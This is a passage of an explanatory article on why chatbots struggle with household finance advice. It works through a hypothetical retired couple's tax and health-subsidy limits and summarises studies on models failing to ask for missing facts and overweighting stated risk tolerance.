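# Why Language Models Fail at Personal Finance Advice That Must Balance Tax, Liquidity and Risk

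## Why household money decisions constrain one another

Personal finance advice is guidance on how a household should save, borrow, invest, insure itself and spend. People have long got it from paid planners, from banks and from relatives. Many now also put their questions to a general-purpose chatbot: an assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which its maker did not build as a financial adviser and which no regulator has authorised as one. Nearly half of the consumers in a survey by the credit bureau Experian had used such tools for their finances or were considering it, according to Kiplinger's *We Gave AI Chatbots 5 Financial Challenges. Here's How They Did*. Of those who had asked a money question, 96% called the experience positive. (Satisfaction is weak evidence here, since the cost of a bad withdrawal may not show up until the tax return a year later.)

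Experts who spoke to Bisaha (2026) for *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* thought that chatbots can get the fundamentals right but may struggle with nuanced questions. Kiplinger found much the same in its own trial of five invented cases. Much of the difficulty arises because a choice made to save tax also changes how much cash a household can access and how much it stands to lose.

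### Tax, liquidity and two kinds of risk

The tax that matters in a decision is the tax the decision triggers. A couple whose income falls in the 12% band owe $1,200 if they take $10,000 out of a retirement account, but nothing if they take it out of a bank account.

Liquidity is how quickly people can get their money without a penalty, a tax charge or a forced sale at a loss. Cash in the bank is very liquid. A share fund is less liquid than it seems, because the owner can sell on any working day but may get a bad price or owe tax on the gain.

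In everyday speech, people often confuse risk tolerance, which is how much risk a person says they are willing to take, with risk capacity, which is how much loss their finances can absorb. Someone who has stayed calm through several market crashes and must pay for a roof repair in March has high risk tolerance but almost no risk capacity for the roof money.

Each of these creates constraints, meaning limits that a plan must respect, such as a sum of cash the household needs by a certain date or an income ceiling for a benefit. These are often interacting constraints, which a plan can't meet one by one because meeting one changes what the others allow. Kiplinger's first case is a small example. A single 35-year-old earns $65,000, spends 30% of it on rent, puts 4% into a workplace retirement plan, owes $1,200 on a credit card and pays $300 a month on a student loan. ChatGPT advised paying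 off the card quickly and doubling the retirement contribution to at least 8%. Claude also advised paying down the card, as well as saving three months' expenses and opening an additional retirement account. Few people would object to any one of these steps, but they all draw on the same income, and Kiplinger's reviewers doubted that it would cover them. The human planner in the trial started from the size of that income and suggested looking for a way to earn more. The trial illustrates this kind of failure but can't establish how often chatbots make it, because it covered only five cases, which the magazine judged informally.

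### Two kinds of question

Some money questions have one answer that anyone can look up. For example, the standard deduction, the part of income exempt from federal income tax, is $33,200 for a married couple filing together in 2027, up from $32,200 (Higham, 2026, *IRS unveils 2027 tax changes*). The yearly limit on payments into a retirement account can be looked up the same way. A chatbot's answer to such a question is either right or wrong, and a marker needs only the official page to check it.

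There is no official page where a household can look up which source of money to use. The answer depends on what the household owns, what it paid for those assets, when it needs the cash, what other income it has that year and which benefits depend on that income. Advisers will differ even when they know all of this. Jillian Ross and Andrew Lo of MIT faced this problem when they wanted to test language models' investment advice and had no correct portfolio to compare it with. In *One Size Fits None* (2026), they concede that "reasonable advisors will disagree on the precise allocations appropriate for a given client". They make a weaker claim, that whatever the right way to match portfolios to clients, one fact about the client should not determine nearly all of the result.

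Open-ended questions about household money can still have wrong answers. Two planners may reasonably prefer different withdrawals, but if one plan forfeits a $20,000 benefit without the planner noticing, that plan is wrong, and simple arithmetic can show it. Much of the testing of chatbots on financial questions depends on finding limits like this that can be checked.

### How a language model produces an answer

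A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is usually a word or part of one. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Developers first train the network to predict enormous quantities of existing text, then to produce answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. The loop that generates the answer contains no ledger of the user's accounts or table of this year's thresholds. A correct figure in the answer comes either from patterns that training left in the network or from text already in the conversation.

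In the simplest setting, the model starts its recommendation immediately, and its first words may commit it to a plan ("I'd draw evenly from your retirement accounts") before it has written out any calculations. Newer models usually write out intermediate reasoning first, sometimes pages of it, because their developers have trained them to. Each line becomes part of the text the model uses to generate the next. Such a model can try a plan, compute the income it creates, compare that income with a limit and start over. But it can make the comparison only if the limit appears in its reasoning, and a user who has never heard of an income limit won't have included it in the prompt.

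Search addresses a different weakness, the constant risk that a model will rely on outdated law. A separate program fetches web pages and adds extracts to the conversation, so the model can use current rules. In Kiplinger's trial, ChatGPT told a 75-year-old that the federal estate tax exemption, $30 million for a married couple, was due to fall, but a July 2025 law had made the high exemption permanent. A cut had been scheduled before that law, and many older texts correctly described it, so outdated training text is probably the cause, though Kiplinger did not look into it.

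Giving a model current market information does not by itself make its advice fit the client. Ross and Lo had GPT-5.4, the most capable OpenAI model they tested, write explanations for 100 invented clients with and without search, and had two other models compare them. The judges preferred the version with search nearly every time for its use of current market conditions, but they called 60% of comparisons a tie on how closely the reasoning followed the individual client. Model judges are imperfect, and these two agreed with each other only moderately, but the difference between the two results is large.

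The last aid is code. The model writes a short program, a computer runs it, and the output goes back into the conversation. This prevents arithmetic errors but not omissions. For example, a script that adds up withdrawals and applies the income tax bands will calculate the exact tax bill, but it will leave out health insurance unless the model included it in the script.

### A couple with enough money

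A hypothetical couple in the United States, both 62 and retired, spends $70,000 a year. In 18 months they will need $90,000 for the deposit on a house, and they want $35,000 left in reserve after that. They say they are comfortable with risk. Their assets total $1,060,000, held in three places.

| Holding | Amount | Income that counts when they take out $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $60,000 | $0 |
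| Taxable index funds (cost: $165,000) | $300,000 | $450 |
| Traditional retirement accounts | $700,000 | $1,000 |

The difficulty is that each source of money adds a different amount to the couple's income, as the right-hand column shows. Spending cash adds nothing. When they sell fund shares, only the gain counts as income. Their gain is $135,000 on $300,000, so 45 cents of every dollar they raise this way counts. Withdrawals from the traditional retirement accounts count in full because the money went in before tax. At 62, the couple are past 59½, the age below which an extra 10% penalty usually applies. The funds also pay $4,500 a year in dividends, which count as income even though the couple reinvest them.

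They need $265,000 over 2027 and 2028, made up of $140,000 for spending and $125,000 for the deposit and the reserve. The cash they already hold covers $60,000, which leaves $205,000 to raise from the funds and the retirement accounts. That figure leaves out income tax, interest on the cash and any change in what they pay for insurance. A finished plan would have to include these, and the tax in particular would increase the amount they need to withdraw.

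A household with $1 million available can cover $205,000 without great strain, but it must decide which money to withdraw and in which year.

### The income limits on their health insurance

Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, starts at 65. Until then the couple buy cover on the marketplace set up by the Affordable Care Act of 2010, and a federal tax credit pays part of the premium. The credit is the premium of a benchmark plan minus a percentage of the household's income, according to the *2027 California State Premium Subsidy Program* (2026) from Covered California, the state's marketplace.

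credit = benchmark premium − (percentage × household income)

The benchmark is the second-cheapest plan in the "silver" tier where the household lives. The percentage rises with income. For 2027 the table in the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2026-26* (2026) runs from 2.15% for the poorest households up to 10.22% for those between three and four times the federal poverty line. (The IRS, or Internal Revenue Service, is the federal tax agency.)

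A household with income above four times the federal poverty line gets no premium tax credit. The line for two people is $21,640, according to HealthCare.gov's *Federal poverty level (FPL)* and the official notice of January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), which puts the cut-off at $86,560. *ACA marketplace 2027* (Sprung, 2026) confirms that cut-off for the current enrolment season. The marketplace compares each year's income with the previous year's poverty line, so the 2026 line applies to the couple's 2027 income. The line for 2028 cover is due in early 2027. Until then, the couple's plan has to use the 2027 limits for both years, though the true ceiling for the second year will probably be a little higher.

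The amount a couple can lose depends on local premiums, which rise steeply with age. Suppose, for illustration, that the benchmark plan costs this hypothetical couple $30,000 a year. With an income of exactly $86,560, they pay 10.22% of it, or $8,846, and the credit covers the other $21,154. If they earn one dollar more, they lose the credit and pay the full $30,000. Congress suspended this income ceiling from 2021 to 2025, so articles from those years correctly told readers that there was no cut-off. *9 Things to Watch for the 2027 ACA Open Enrollment Period* (2026), from the health policy research group KFF, links the end of the more generous credits to higher premium payments by enrollees. Sprung adds that average benchmark premiums are up 13% for 2027, after a 26% rise the year before. Since the credit grows with the benchmark premium, each rise increases what a couple lose by exceeding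 the ceiling.

They also cannot keep the money if they cross it by accident. Most people take the credit in advance, based on an estimate of the coming year's income, and settle the difference on their tax return. Gaba (2026) warns in *Navigating TrumpCare 2.0* that there is no longer any cap on how much of the credit they may have to repay if the estimate is too low.

The couple can also lose the credit by earning too little. A household with income below the poverty line, $21,640 for two, probably gets no help with a marketplace plan, according to HealthCare.gov, although it may qualify for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The states that have expanded Medicaid (all but ten) use it to cover households below 138% of the poverty line, or $29,863 for two, according to GoodRx. An income between $29,863 and $86,560 therefore keeps the couple eligible for the credit whether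 or not their state has expanded Medicaid.

Income tax also has thresholds, and the IRS (2026) announced those for 2027 on 5 November. Newsroom America's *IRS Announces 2027 Tax Inflation Adjustments, Standard Deduction Rises to $33,200* (2026) lists the income tax bands below, and MarketWatch's *Here are the 2027 capital-gains tax rates for each income level* (2026) gives the threshold for investment gains.

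| Threshold for a couple, 2027 | Applies to | What changes above it |
|---|---|---|
| $21,640 | Household income | The credit begins, in states without expanded Medicaid |
| $29,863 | Household income | The credit begins, in states with expanded Medicaid |
| $86,560 | Household income | The whole credit ends |
| $25,600 | Taxable income | The income tax rate goes from 10% to 12% |
| $104,050 | Taxable income | The income tax rate goes from 12% to 22% |
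| $102,100 | Taxable income | The rate on long-term gains goes from 0% to 15% |

All six are income thresholds, where a tax rate changes or a benefit begins or ends, sometimes all at once, but their effects differ greatly. When a couple move into a higher tax band, an extra $100 costs them a few dollars because the higher rate applies only to income above the threshold, whereas an extra $100 above $86,560 costs this couple $21,154.

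Taxable income is what remains after the $33,200 standard deduction. The premium tax credit depends instead on household income, which is income before that deduction, with a few additions. According to HealthCare.gov, this figure does not appear on the tax return. It includes investment gains in full, even those taxed at 0%. A couple can therefore owe no income tax and still have too much income to qualify for the credit.

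### Three sensible rules, and what each one breaks

This couple can meet every limit at once, but not by following any of three rules that a planner, a newspaper column or a chatbot might well offer.

One common rule is to draw on retirement accounts in equal yearly amounts, to avoid a large tax bill in any single year. Half of $205,000 is $102,500, and dividends bring the couple's income to $107,000 a year. After the standard deduction they have $69,300 of ordinary taxable income, well inside the 12% band, and owe about $7,800. (This assumes the dividends qualify for the 0% rate, as most dividends from share funds do.) At the end of the first year they hold $92,500, enough for the deposit. But their income is $20,440 over the ceiling for the insurance credit in both years, so they lose the credit twice, and each loss is more than double that year's tax bill.

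Another rule is to start with whatever carries the lowest tax and to remove market risk early. Following this rule, the couple sell $205,000 of the funds in 2027. The gain is $92,250, and dividends bring their income to $96,750. After the standard deduction, $63,550 remains, all of it long-term gains and dividends. This is below $102,100, so they owe no federal income tax. But their income is $10,190 over the ceiling for the credit, so they lose it for 2027. In 2028 they have all the cash they need and sell nothing. Their only income is the dividends on the remaining funds, which are about $1,400 if they shrink in line with the holding and at most $4,500. That is below the floor, so the same sale also loses them the credit for 2028.

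The third rule is to invest according to the couple's stated tolerance for risk. They say they are comfortable with risk, and shares have usually beaten cash over long periods, so the deposit money stays in the funds until it is due. If shares fall 30% in the meantime, $90,000 becomes $63,000. Falls of that size are uncommon, but they happen (American shares dropped by about a third in five weeks in early 2020), and 18 months leaves little time to wait for a recovery. The couple would still need $90,000 for the deposit, however comfortable they are with risk.

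If they take the missing $27,000 from the reserve, $8,000 is left of the $35,000 they wanted to keep. If they take it from the retirement accounts, that year's income rises by $27,000, which uses up nearly half of the $56,697 between the floor and the ceiling, so the loss in the share market also creates a problem with their health insurance.

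## Getting the facts of a person's case

A planner can warn this couple about the insurance credit only after finding out that they buy their cover on the marketplace. The planner also needs to know that they want a house in 18 months, so that the deposit stays out of shares. People who ask a chatbot for help may leave out such facts because they don't realise that the answer depends on them. The couple might naturally ask, "We're 62 and retired with about $1 million. How should we draw it down?" and mention neither fact.

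A professional adviser has a legal duty to ask about a client's circumstances, because the suitability rule requires a recommendation to fit the client's whole situation. Ross and Lo explain that this obliges the adviser to assess the client's risk capacity as well as their risk tolerance. An adviser can fail in this duty by never learning a fact, or by relying on an answer that the client would not give if asked again.

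### Models usually answer without asking

People tell chatbots little about their money. When Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked American adults to describe their finances for a chatbot, only 34% mentioned a dollar amount (*AI Financial Advice*, 2026). A model could ask for the missing details, as a planner does at a first meeting, but most models seldom do.

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured how seldom models ask for missing information. They took complete requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant, made the goal vague, sometimes removed details as well, and gave the results to seven models. A simulated user would supply any missing information a model asked for. The highest rate was for GPT-5.4, which asked a question in 10.8% of the requests that lacked both a clear goal and details, and answered the rest without asking. The requests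 covered all kinds of subjects and the models are no longer the newest, so the exact rates may not hold for financial advice today.

Models seem able to recognize when a question is ambiguous, but they rarely ask for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) had ten older models classify questions as ambiguous or clear. Most of the models caught a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous, so this is less impressive than it sounds. When the same models had to answer the questions, even the one that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time, and giving the models relevant documents made them ask less. If the same holds for money questions, a chatbot that has fetched articles on retirement withdrawals may be less likely to ask how the user gets health insurance.

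In a trial by Zhang and colleagues, simply telling one model to ask for missing information raised how often it did so from 2% to 47%, but the model also questioned 43% of users whose requests were already complete. Training worked much better. The researchers rewarded each question for the information it recovered and the quality of the answer it later made possible, and the trained model asked about 91% of the vaguest requests and only 5% of the complete ones. The simulated user always cooperated, but real users sometimes don't.

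Developers also have a reason to discourage models from asking questions, since trivial ones waste the user's time. *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces an OpenAI rule that tells models to attempt an answer in most cases and mention what other information would help, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm. The rule is sensible for a dinner recipe, but it is circular for the couple, because a wrong assumption about their income can cost them $21,154 and a model can't work that out until it has learned how they are insured.

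Longer reasoning does not guarantee that a model will ask for missing facts either. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) tested reasoning models on mathematics problems with missing information. Even when explicitly told to ask for it, the models did so only about half the time, though the questions they asked were mostly the right ones.

### A correct number for the wrong person

A model can give an investor the wrong answer if it assumes a missing fact instead of finding it out. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) used Indian mutual funds, for which the right answer could be calculated for every kind of investor. In one case, a client living abroad asked how much money a sale would bring in. Tax would be deducted before the payment reached the bank, leaving 536,350 rupees. An adviser who assumed the client was a resident would overstate the amount by 16,484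 rupees. The question didn't mention residence, and in one run the model never used the tool that could look up the client's profile.

In another of their cases, which is closer to the couple's, the client had already made 60,000 rupees of taxable gains that year, using up part of a yearly exemption. The tax on the next sale was therefore 26,145 rupees, but an adviser who missed the earlier gains would calculate 18,345.

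Weaker models assumed a default investor or applied an old tax rule, while the newest ones gathered the facts unprompted. Forcing a weaker model to look up the missing fact brought that fact into the conversation, but the model did not always use it. Yadav and colleagues chose their main models for this part because they had failed in earlier trials, so their results explain how the failure happens but can't show how common it is.

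Such errors are hard to catch because the numbers are genuine and match the fund's records. Checking the citations may not reveal the errors either. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from questions to three research agents, which are programs that run many searches before writing a long report. The reports met the user's needs less well, but for the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the sources supported the claims about as reliably as before.

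Users can volunteer more about themselves, but this helps less than one might expect. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) had a model rate the safety of financial and health advice from 1 to 7. For the most vulnerable users, the same answers scored 5 when the judge saw only the question and 3 when it also saw who was asking. When the question included up to five personal facts, such as income and debts, the judge that knew the user scored the advice almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge that knew only what the question said. The paper did not check the model's ratings against human experts, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size. On financial topics, nearly four of the five facts that users said they would disclose were also among the five that professionals ranked as most relevant. But users chose these facts from a list of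 14, which they would not have when talking to a chatbot.

A developer can instead give the model a list of the facts it needs. The adviser in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) has a set of preferences to collect and keeps asking questions, checking after each reply, until it has covered them all. *InvestorNerd* (2026) starts from a completed questionnaire. Its prompt instructs the model to use every answer and to suggest that the user look into anything missing, so the user gets a full plan but has to fill the gaps afterward. Both approaches require someone to put the right items on the list. An adviser that asks about goals, income and retirement dates, but not about health insurance, could still send the couple over the income ceiling. Ross and Lo leave open whether models that gather facts over several turns give better investment advice than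 models that answer a single prompt.

### What ChatGPT can read from linked accounts

OpenAI has tried to reduce how much the user has to type. On 15 May 2026 it launched Finances, a feature that lets ChatGPT read a user's accounts. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), the feature was at first only for American subscribers to the Pro plan, and OpenAI extended it to the cheaper Plus plan on 25 June. Free users in the United States now have it too, according to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*.

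The feature reads balances, transactions, investments and debts. The data comes through Plaid, a company that connects apps to more than 12,000 financial institutions, and users can separately link their Experian credit report. ChatGPT can't move money or make trades. What it can read depends on the institution, since some share a balance but not the individual investments, full transaction history or loan interest rates.

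For the couple, linked accounts would supply the easiest part of what a planner needs.

| Fact about the couple | Can linked accounts supply it? | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and investment balances | Usually | How much they can withdraw |
| What they paid for the funds | Only if the institution shares it | How much income a sale creates |
| Insurance from the marketplace | At most, a premium payment | Whether the income ceiling matters |
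| House deposit in 18 months | No | How much to keep out of shares |
| A planned move to another state | No | Their premium and the lower income limit |
| Willingness to accept losses | No | How to invest money they won't need soon |

Even a small gap in the data can be expensive. Suppose the fund company shares the $300,000 balance but not the $165,000 the couple paid, and nobody asks them what they paid, so the model uses an estimate of $180,000. If they sell $205,000 of the funds in 2027, their income appears to be $86,500, $60 below the ceiling for the insurance credit. Their real income is $96,750, so if they took the credit in advance, they have to repay all of it, about $21,000.

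Other facts don't appear in any account records. A monthly salary produces the same bank record whether the job is secure or about to end. To address this, ChatGPT can save "financial memories" of what a user mentions, such as a planned purchase, a loan from parents or a sum they want to keep in the bank. The user still has to think to mention these facts, or the model has to ask. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that a helpful answer must account for goals and timing as well as balances and debts, and make clear when more information is needed.

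Fuller disclosure can also compromise other people's privacy. Rosanna Bellini of New York University warns in NYU's *ChatGPT Is Ready to Connect to Your Bank Accounts* that linking a joint account can expose a spouse's finances without the spouse's consent.

### The same person gives a different answer

Account records don't show a client's attitude to risk, so an adviser has to ask about it, and people don't answer very consistently. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) starts from a national American survey in which the same people answered the same question about risk in 2007 and again in 2009. They chose from four answers, ranging from taking substantial financial risks to taking none. Of 3,712 people, 41% chose a different answer the second time.

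The average answer barely changed between the two interviews, so there was no general retreat from risk, although the financial crisis fell in between and some people surely became more cautious. The paper also has data on 171 people in Basel and Berlin who rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 twice, six months apart and with no crisis in between. Of these, 36% changed their rating by two points or more.

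Next they tested how this inconsistency affects a chatbot's advice. They drew 800 real households from the American survey and wrote two prompts for each, giving age, education, income, net worth and financial assets. The prompts differed only in the risk answer, with the first using the household's answer from 2007 and the second its answer from 2009. Seven models from five companies, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, then recommended what percentage of the household's financial assets to hold in stocks.

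Depending on the model, the recommended share moved by an average of 10 to 16 percentage points across all households, and by 24 to 35 points among the minority whose answer had changed. Language models vary a little even when the prompt stays the same, but sending identical prompts twice moved the advice by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Rewording the prompt made little difference to the size of these shifts, even when it told the model to act as a fiduciary (an adviser bound to put the client's interest first).

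Swings this large come from how heavily the models lean on the risk answer compared with everything else in the profile. For clients aged 60 and over who changed their answer, the average swing was 29 points. On the couple's $1,060,000, that would move more than $300,000 between shares and safer assets. Clients under 40 got the least stable advice, partly because they changed their answers more often and partly because the models moved further when they did. (The models limit how much stock they recommend to older people, which leaves less room for a swing.)

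Bakshi and colleagues measured only recommendations, so they don't know whether anyone would have followed the advice or lost money because of it. They also don't claim that human advisers are steadier, since any adviser who ties the portfolio closely to one unreliable answer would have the same problem.

### How much weight a noisy answer deserves

Some of this movement is justified, because a client who really has become more cautious should get more cautious advice. The researchers estimated how much was justified using classical test theory, a set of statistical methods for separating what a test measures from its errors.

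A client's answer is x = t + e, where t is their true attitude and e is noise, such as a bad mood or a misread option. The answer's reliability, ρ, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from true attitudes. If attitudes stay the same between two interviews and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between the two answers equals ρ. That correlation was 0.47 in the American survey. The other facts in the profile, such as age and wealth, also predict some of the variation in answers. That share, R², was 0.21.

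Now let m be the answer that the facts alone would predict for this client. The best linear estimate of the client's true attitude starts at m and moves some fraction λ of the way towards the answer they gave:

estimated attitude = m + λ(x − m)

The right λ is the covariance of t − m with x − m, divided by the variance of x − m. Since x − m is just t − m plus noise that is unrelated to anything else, the covariance is the variance of t − m. That equals var(t) − var(m), because m is also the best linear prediction of t from the facts. In the same way, the variance of x − m is var(x) − var(m). Dividing the top and bottom by var(x) gives:

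λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

If the variation in answers is 100 units, true attitudes account for 47 and noise for 53. The facts predict 21 units, all of them from true attitudes. Of the 79 units the facts can't predict, only 26, about a third, come from true attitudes. So if the facts suggest that a client belongs at level 2 and the client picks level 3, the best estimate is about a third of the way from 2 to 3, or 2.33.

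This value of λ treats every change in answers between 2007 and 2009 as noise. If some people really changed their minds, the answer is more reliable than 0.47 suggests. Judging whether the models overreact requires another assumption, because nobody can observe how a model would advise a client whose true attitude it knew. The researchers therefore added a line stating that answers to the risk question are very reliable, and assumed that a model responds to this version as it would to the client's true attitude.

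On that assumption, the models hardly discount the answer at all. Without the extra line, five of them responded at least 96% as strongly as with it, and the two Claude models 77% and 89% as strongly. The formula would allow 33%. But a model might ignore the extra line and discount the answer silently in both versions, and then the comparison would exaggerate its overreaction. The conclusion also depends on ρ:

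| Assumed reliability (ρ) | Discount (λ) | Actual swing as a multiple of the swing the formula allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 (two-year survey) | 0.33 | 2.4 to 3.3 |
| 0.57 (six-month retest) | 0.46 | 1.8 to 2.4 |
| 0.68 | 0.59 | 1.4 to 1.8 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.1 to 1.5 |

The researchers know of no single risk question with a reliability as high as 0.80, so the models probably overreact, but it is uncertain by how much. The swings were measured directly and don't depend on how reliable the question is.

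### Three ways to steady the advice

The simplest remedy is to add a warning, and Bakshi and colleagues tried one stating that the answer is not very reliable and that about 4 in 10 people choose a different one two years later. The warning cut the average swing by 4 to 9 points for six of the models, but by only 1.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. The formula moves each client towards what their own facts predict, whereas the warned models moved everyone towards a generic middle and gave more weight to age. For clients who had said they would take no financial risk, the average recommended share in stocks rose from 4% to 22%.

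A second option is to ask more questions. The researchers added the Basel and Berlin participants' answers on how likely they would be to put part of their income into a growth fund, a conservative stock or government bonds. The swing shrank for most models, but the differences between clients' advice shrank too, so the advice became no more stable relative to how much it was personalised. It also became more cautious, with 6 to 12 points less in stocks. These questions were about particular products, and better ones might help more. By a standard formula, averaging three equivalent questions, each with a reliability of 0.47, would give a reliability of 3 × 0.47 / (1 + 2 × 0.47), or 0.73. Nobody has yet tried this on the models.

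The last remedy was to ask the client which answer they meant. In this test, 200 households had an earlier answer on record and gave a new one that was one level away. The adviser asked whether the difference reflected a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or uncertainty. In one version, the client said they had misread the options and the old answer still held. In another, they said they had changed their mind. The advice should change only in the second version.

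| What the model had to go on | Movement when the new answer was a mistake | Movement when the change was real |
|---|---|---|
| The new answer alone | 33.5 points | 33.2 points |
| The new answer and the warning | 17.8 points | 17.5 points |
| The new answer, the question and the reply | 1.9 points | 36.8 points |

The warning halved both movements because it gave the model no way to tell a slip from a change of mind. The question removed almost all of the unwanted movement and kept the rest. Putting the same question and reply into a single prompt worked about as well, so the benefit came from the information rather than the back-and-forth.

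This was a best case because the researchers supplied the question and wrote perfectly clear replies. In practice, a chatbot might not ask the question, or the client might answer, "I'm not sure, somewhere in between."

### Whether discounting overrides the client

One can object in principle to discounting a client's answer at all, because clients should decide how much risk they are willing to take. An adviser who adjusts the answer towards what people of the same age and wealth usually say is replacing the client's preference with an average. The move from 4% to 22% in stocks shows how large the change can be. It would apply even to a retiree who truthfully refuses all risk because a crash once wiped out their savings.

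Bakshi and colleagues argue that discounting a client's stated caution overrides their wishes if the caution is real but corrects a mistake if they ticked the wrong box, and that a single answer can't show which is the case. This seems a strong reason not to discount the answer without telling the client. It is a weaker reason to take the answer at face value, because a client who misread the options would then get a portfolio that doesn't match their wishes. Asking the client avoids the dilemma if they can give a clear reply. If they can't, an adviser could still apply the discount openly and let them reject it.

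The objection also applies only to willingness to take risk. Cutting the stock share of the couple's whole portfolio because most 62-year-olds are more cautious would contradict what they say about risk. An adviser can still keep their $90,000 deposit in cash without contradicting them, because that decision depends on their capacity to take risk.

An adviser can't compare a first-time user's answer with an earlier one. The researchers also suggest asking a follow-up question when a client's answer conflicts with other facts about them, such as when a couple say they are comfortable with risk but need most of their cash in 18 months. They did not test this suggestion or whether a model would notice such a conflict without help.

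## Weighing all the facts instead of one

Suppose the couple tell a chatbot their ages, their three holdings, their marketplace insurance, the deposit due in 18 months and their comfort with risk. The chatbot can mention all of this and still recommend the same portfolio it would give anyone comfortable with risk. Ross and Lo call this heuristic collapse, meaning that a model reduces a decision with many factors to one or two of them. It is hard to catch in a single answer, because the answer will read as tailored and may even be good advice. To find it, someone has to vary the facts many times and see which facts change the recommendation.

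### A thousand invented clients

Ross and Lo invented 1,000 clients who differed in age, income, savings, debt, dependents, risk tolerance, investment experience, timeline, education and marital status, and in goals such as retirement. They set the traits by Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts the range of each trait into slices, draws from every slice and combines the draws at random. Among real people, older clients tend to have more savings, so advice that follows age looks much like advice that follows savings. Among the invented clients, the correlations between age, income and savings were all below 0.07, which let the researchers tell these influences apart. (The price is some odd clients, since nothing stops the method from producing a 75-year-old who is investing for the next 30 years.)

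Each prompt described one client and listed 20 products, including savings accounts, Treasury bonds, share funds, gold, cryptocurrency and a college savings plan. The model had to choose products, give percentages that added up to 100 and explain how the client's profile led to those choices. The researchers tested GPT-4o, from 2024, and the Nano, Mini and full versions of GPT-5.4.

They then imitated each language model with surrogates, small statistical models that predict the recommended percentage for each of seven product groups from the client's traits. Some surrogates were random forests, which average many decision trees that sort clients by yes-or-no questions, and others were ridge regressions, which are linear formulas with a penalty on large coefficients. The researchers kept whichever predicted better for clients not used in the fitting. For GPT-4o's share holdings, the surrogate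 explained 88% of the variation (R² = 0.882), so a fairly simple rule could reproduce most of what GPT-4o did.

A surrogate also reveals how much each trait contributes to the prediction. In a forest, a trait's importance is the amount by which questions about it reduce the error. In a regression, it is the size of the trait's coefficient. Dividing each importance by the total gives shares s₁, s₂ and so on, which add up to 1. Feature concentration is the sum of their squares:

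FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

Economists use the same sum to measure how much a few firms dominate a market. If three traits have shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the concentration is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. If each has a third, it is 0.33. The maximum is 1, when one trait has the entire share. A high concentration means little if the surrogate predicts badly, so Ross and Lo looked for it together with a high R².

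### What moved the recommendations

GPT-4o's concentration was 0.780 for equities (shares and share funds), 0.704 for tax-advantaged accounts and 0.683 for cash and savings. Ross and Lo report that stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight across most models, which recommended shares to aggressive clients and bonds to conservative ones. Age and timeline carried much less weight, and income carried almost none.

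Their appendix lists the most influential trait for each group of products, with and without web search:

| Part of the portfolio | GPT-4o: top trait | Share without search → with search | GPT-5.4: top trait | Share without search → with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equities | Risk tolerance | 88% → 81% | Risk tolerance | 55% → 51% |
| Bonds | Risk tolerance | 74% → 75% | Risk tolerance | 52% → 43% |
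| Cash and savings | Risk tolerance | 82% → 42% | Liquid assets | 30% → 48% |
| Tax-advantaged accounts | Education goal | 84% → 61% | Education goal | 73% → 61% |

Risk tolerance accounts for 0.778 (0.882 squared) of the 0.780 concentration for GPT-4o's equities. Nothing else about the client made a noticeable difference.

The high figure for tax-advantaged accounts is less worrying. It came mostly from whether the client was saving for education, presumably because the menu included a college savings plan, which is of little use to other clients. An adviser would be right to decide on that product from that one fact, so high concentration is not a mistake in itself.

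The GPT-5.4 family showed less collapse. For equities, the full model's top trait had a 55% share of the weight, which implies a concentration between 0.31 and 0.51, depending on how the other 45% divides among the remaining traits. For cash, the full model gave the most weight to the client's liquid assets, which are part of risk capacity. The range of 57% to 88% therefore fits GPT-4o and Nano better than the two larger GPT-5.4 models, which never gave risk tolerance more than about 55% of the weight without search. Size alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the full model depended on risk tolerance for equities at least as much as Mini did.

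### Search made many portfolios more alike

The models never searched the web when search was merely available, and they did so for only 0.7% of clients when the prompt encouraged it. Ross and Lo therefore required them to search and told them to look up interest rates, recent market performance and economic conditions.

For GPT-4o, search cut the concentration for cash by 65% and for tax-advantaged accounts by 45%, but barely affected bonds. The paper's text reports a 16% rise for equities, but this is probably a sign error, because the top share fell from 88% to 81%, which implies that concentration fell by 12% to 16%. The effects on the GPT-5.4 models were smaller, and for equities, Mini came to depend more on risk tolerance.

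The surrogates also predicted most of GPT-4o's allocations less well when GPT-4o used search. Ross and Lo think this suggests the model was using more of the client's traits. It could also mean that the allocations depended partly on whatever pages the search returned, which would not help the client.

Search spread each client's money over more kinds of investment but made different clients' portfolios more alike. The researchers measured likeness by comparing two portfolios product by product, adding up the smaller percentages and dividing by the sum of the larger ones. If one client holds 60% shares and 40% bonds and another holds the reverse, the result is (40 + 40) / (60 + 60), or 0.67. Identical portfolios score 1. With search, the average score rose from 0.36 to 0.43 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.33 to 0.42 for Nano, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.26. One likely reason is that interest rates and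 market conditions are the same for every client, so search added the same material to every prompt.

GPT-5.4 spread its weight over more facts than GPT-4o did, but its portfolios differed less from client to client. Both can be true because concentration measures how influence is divided among the facts, not their total influence. A model that gave every client nearly the same portfolio could still have a low concentration.

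### Models from other companies

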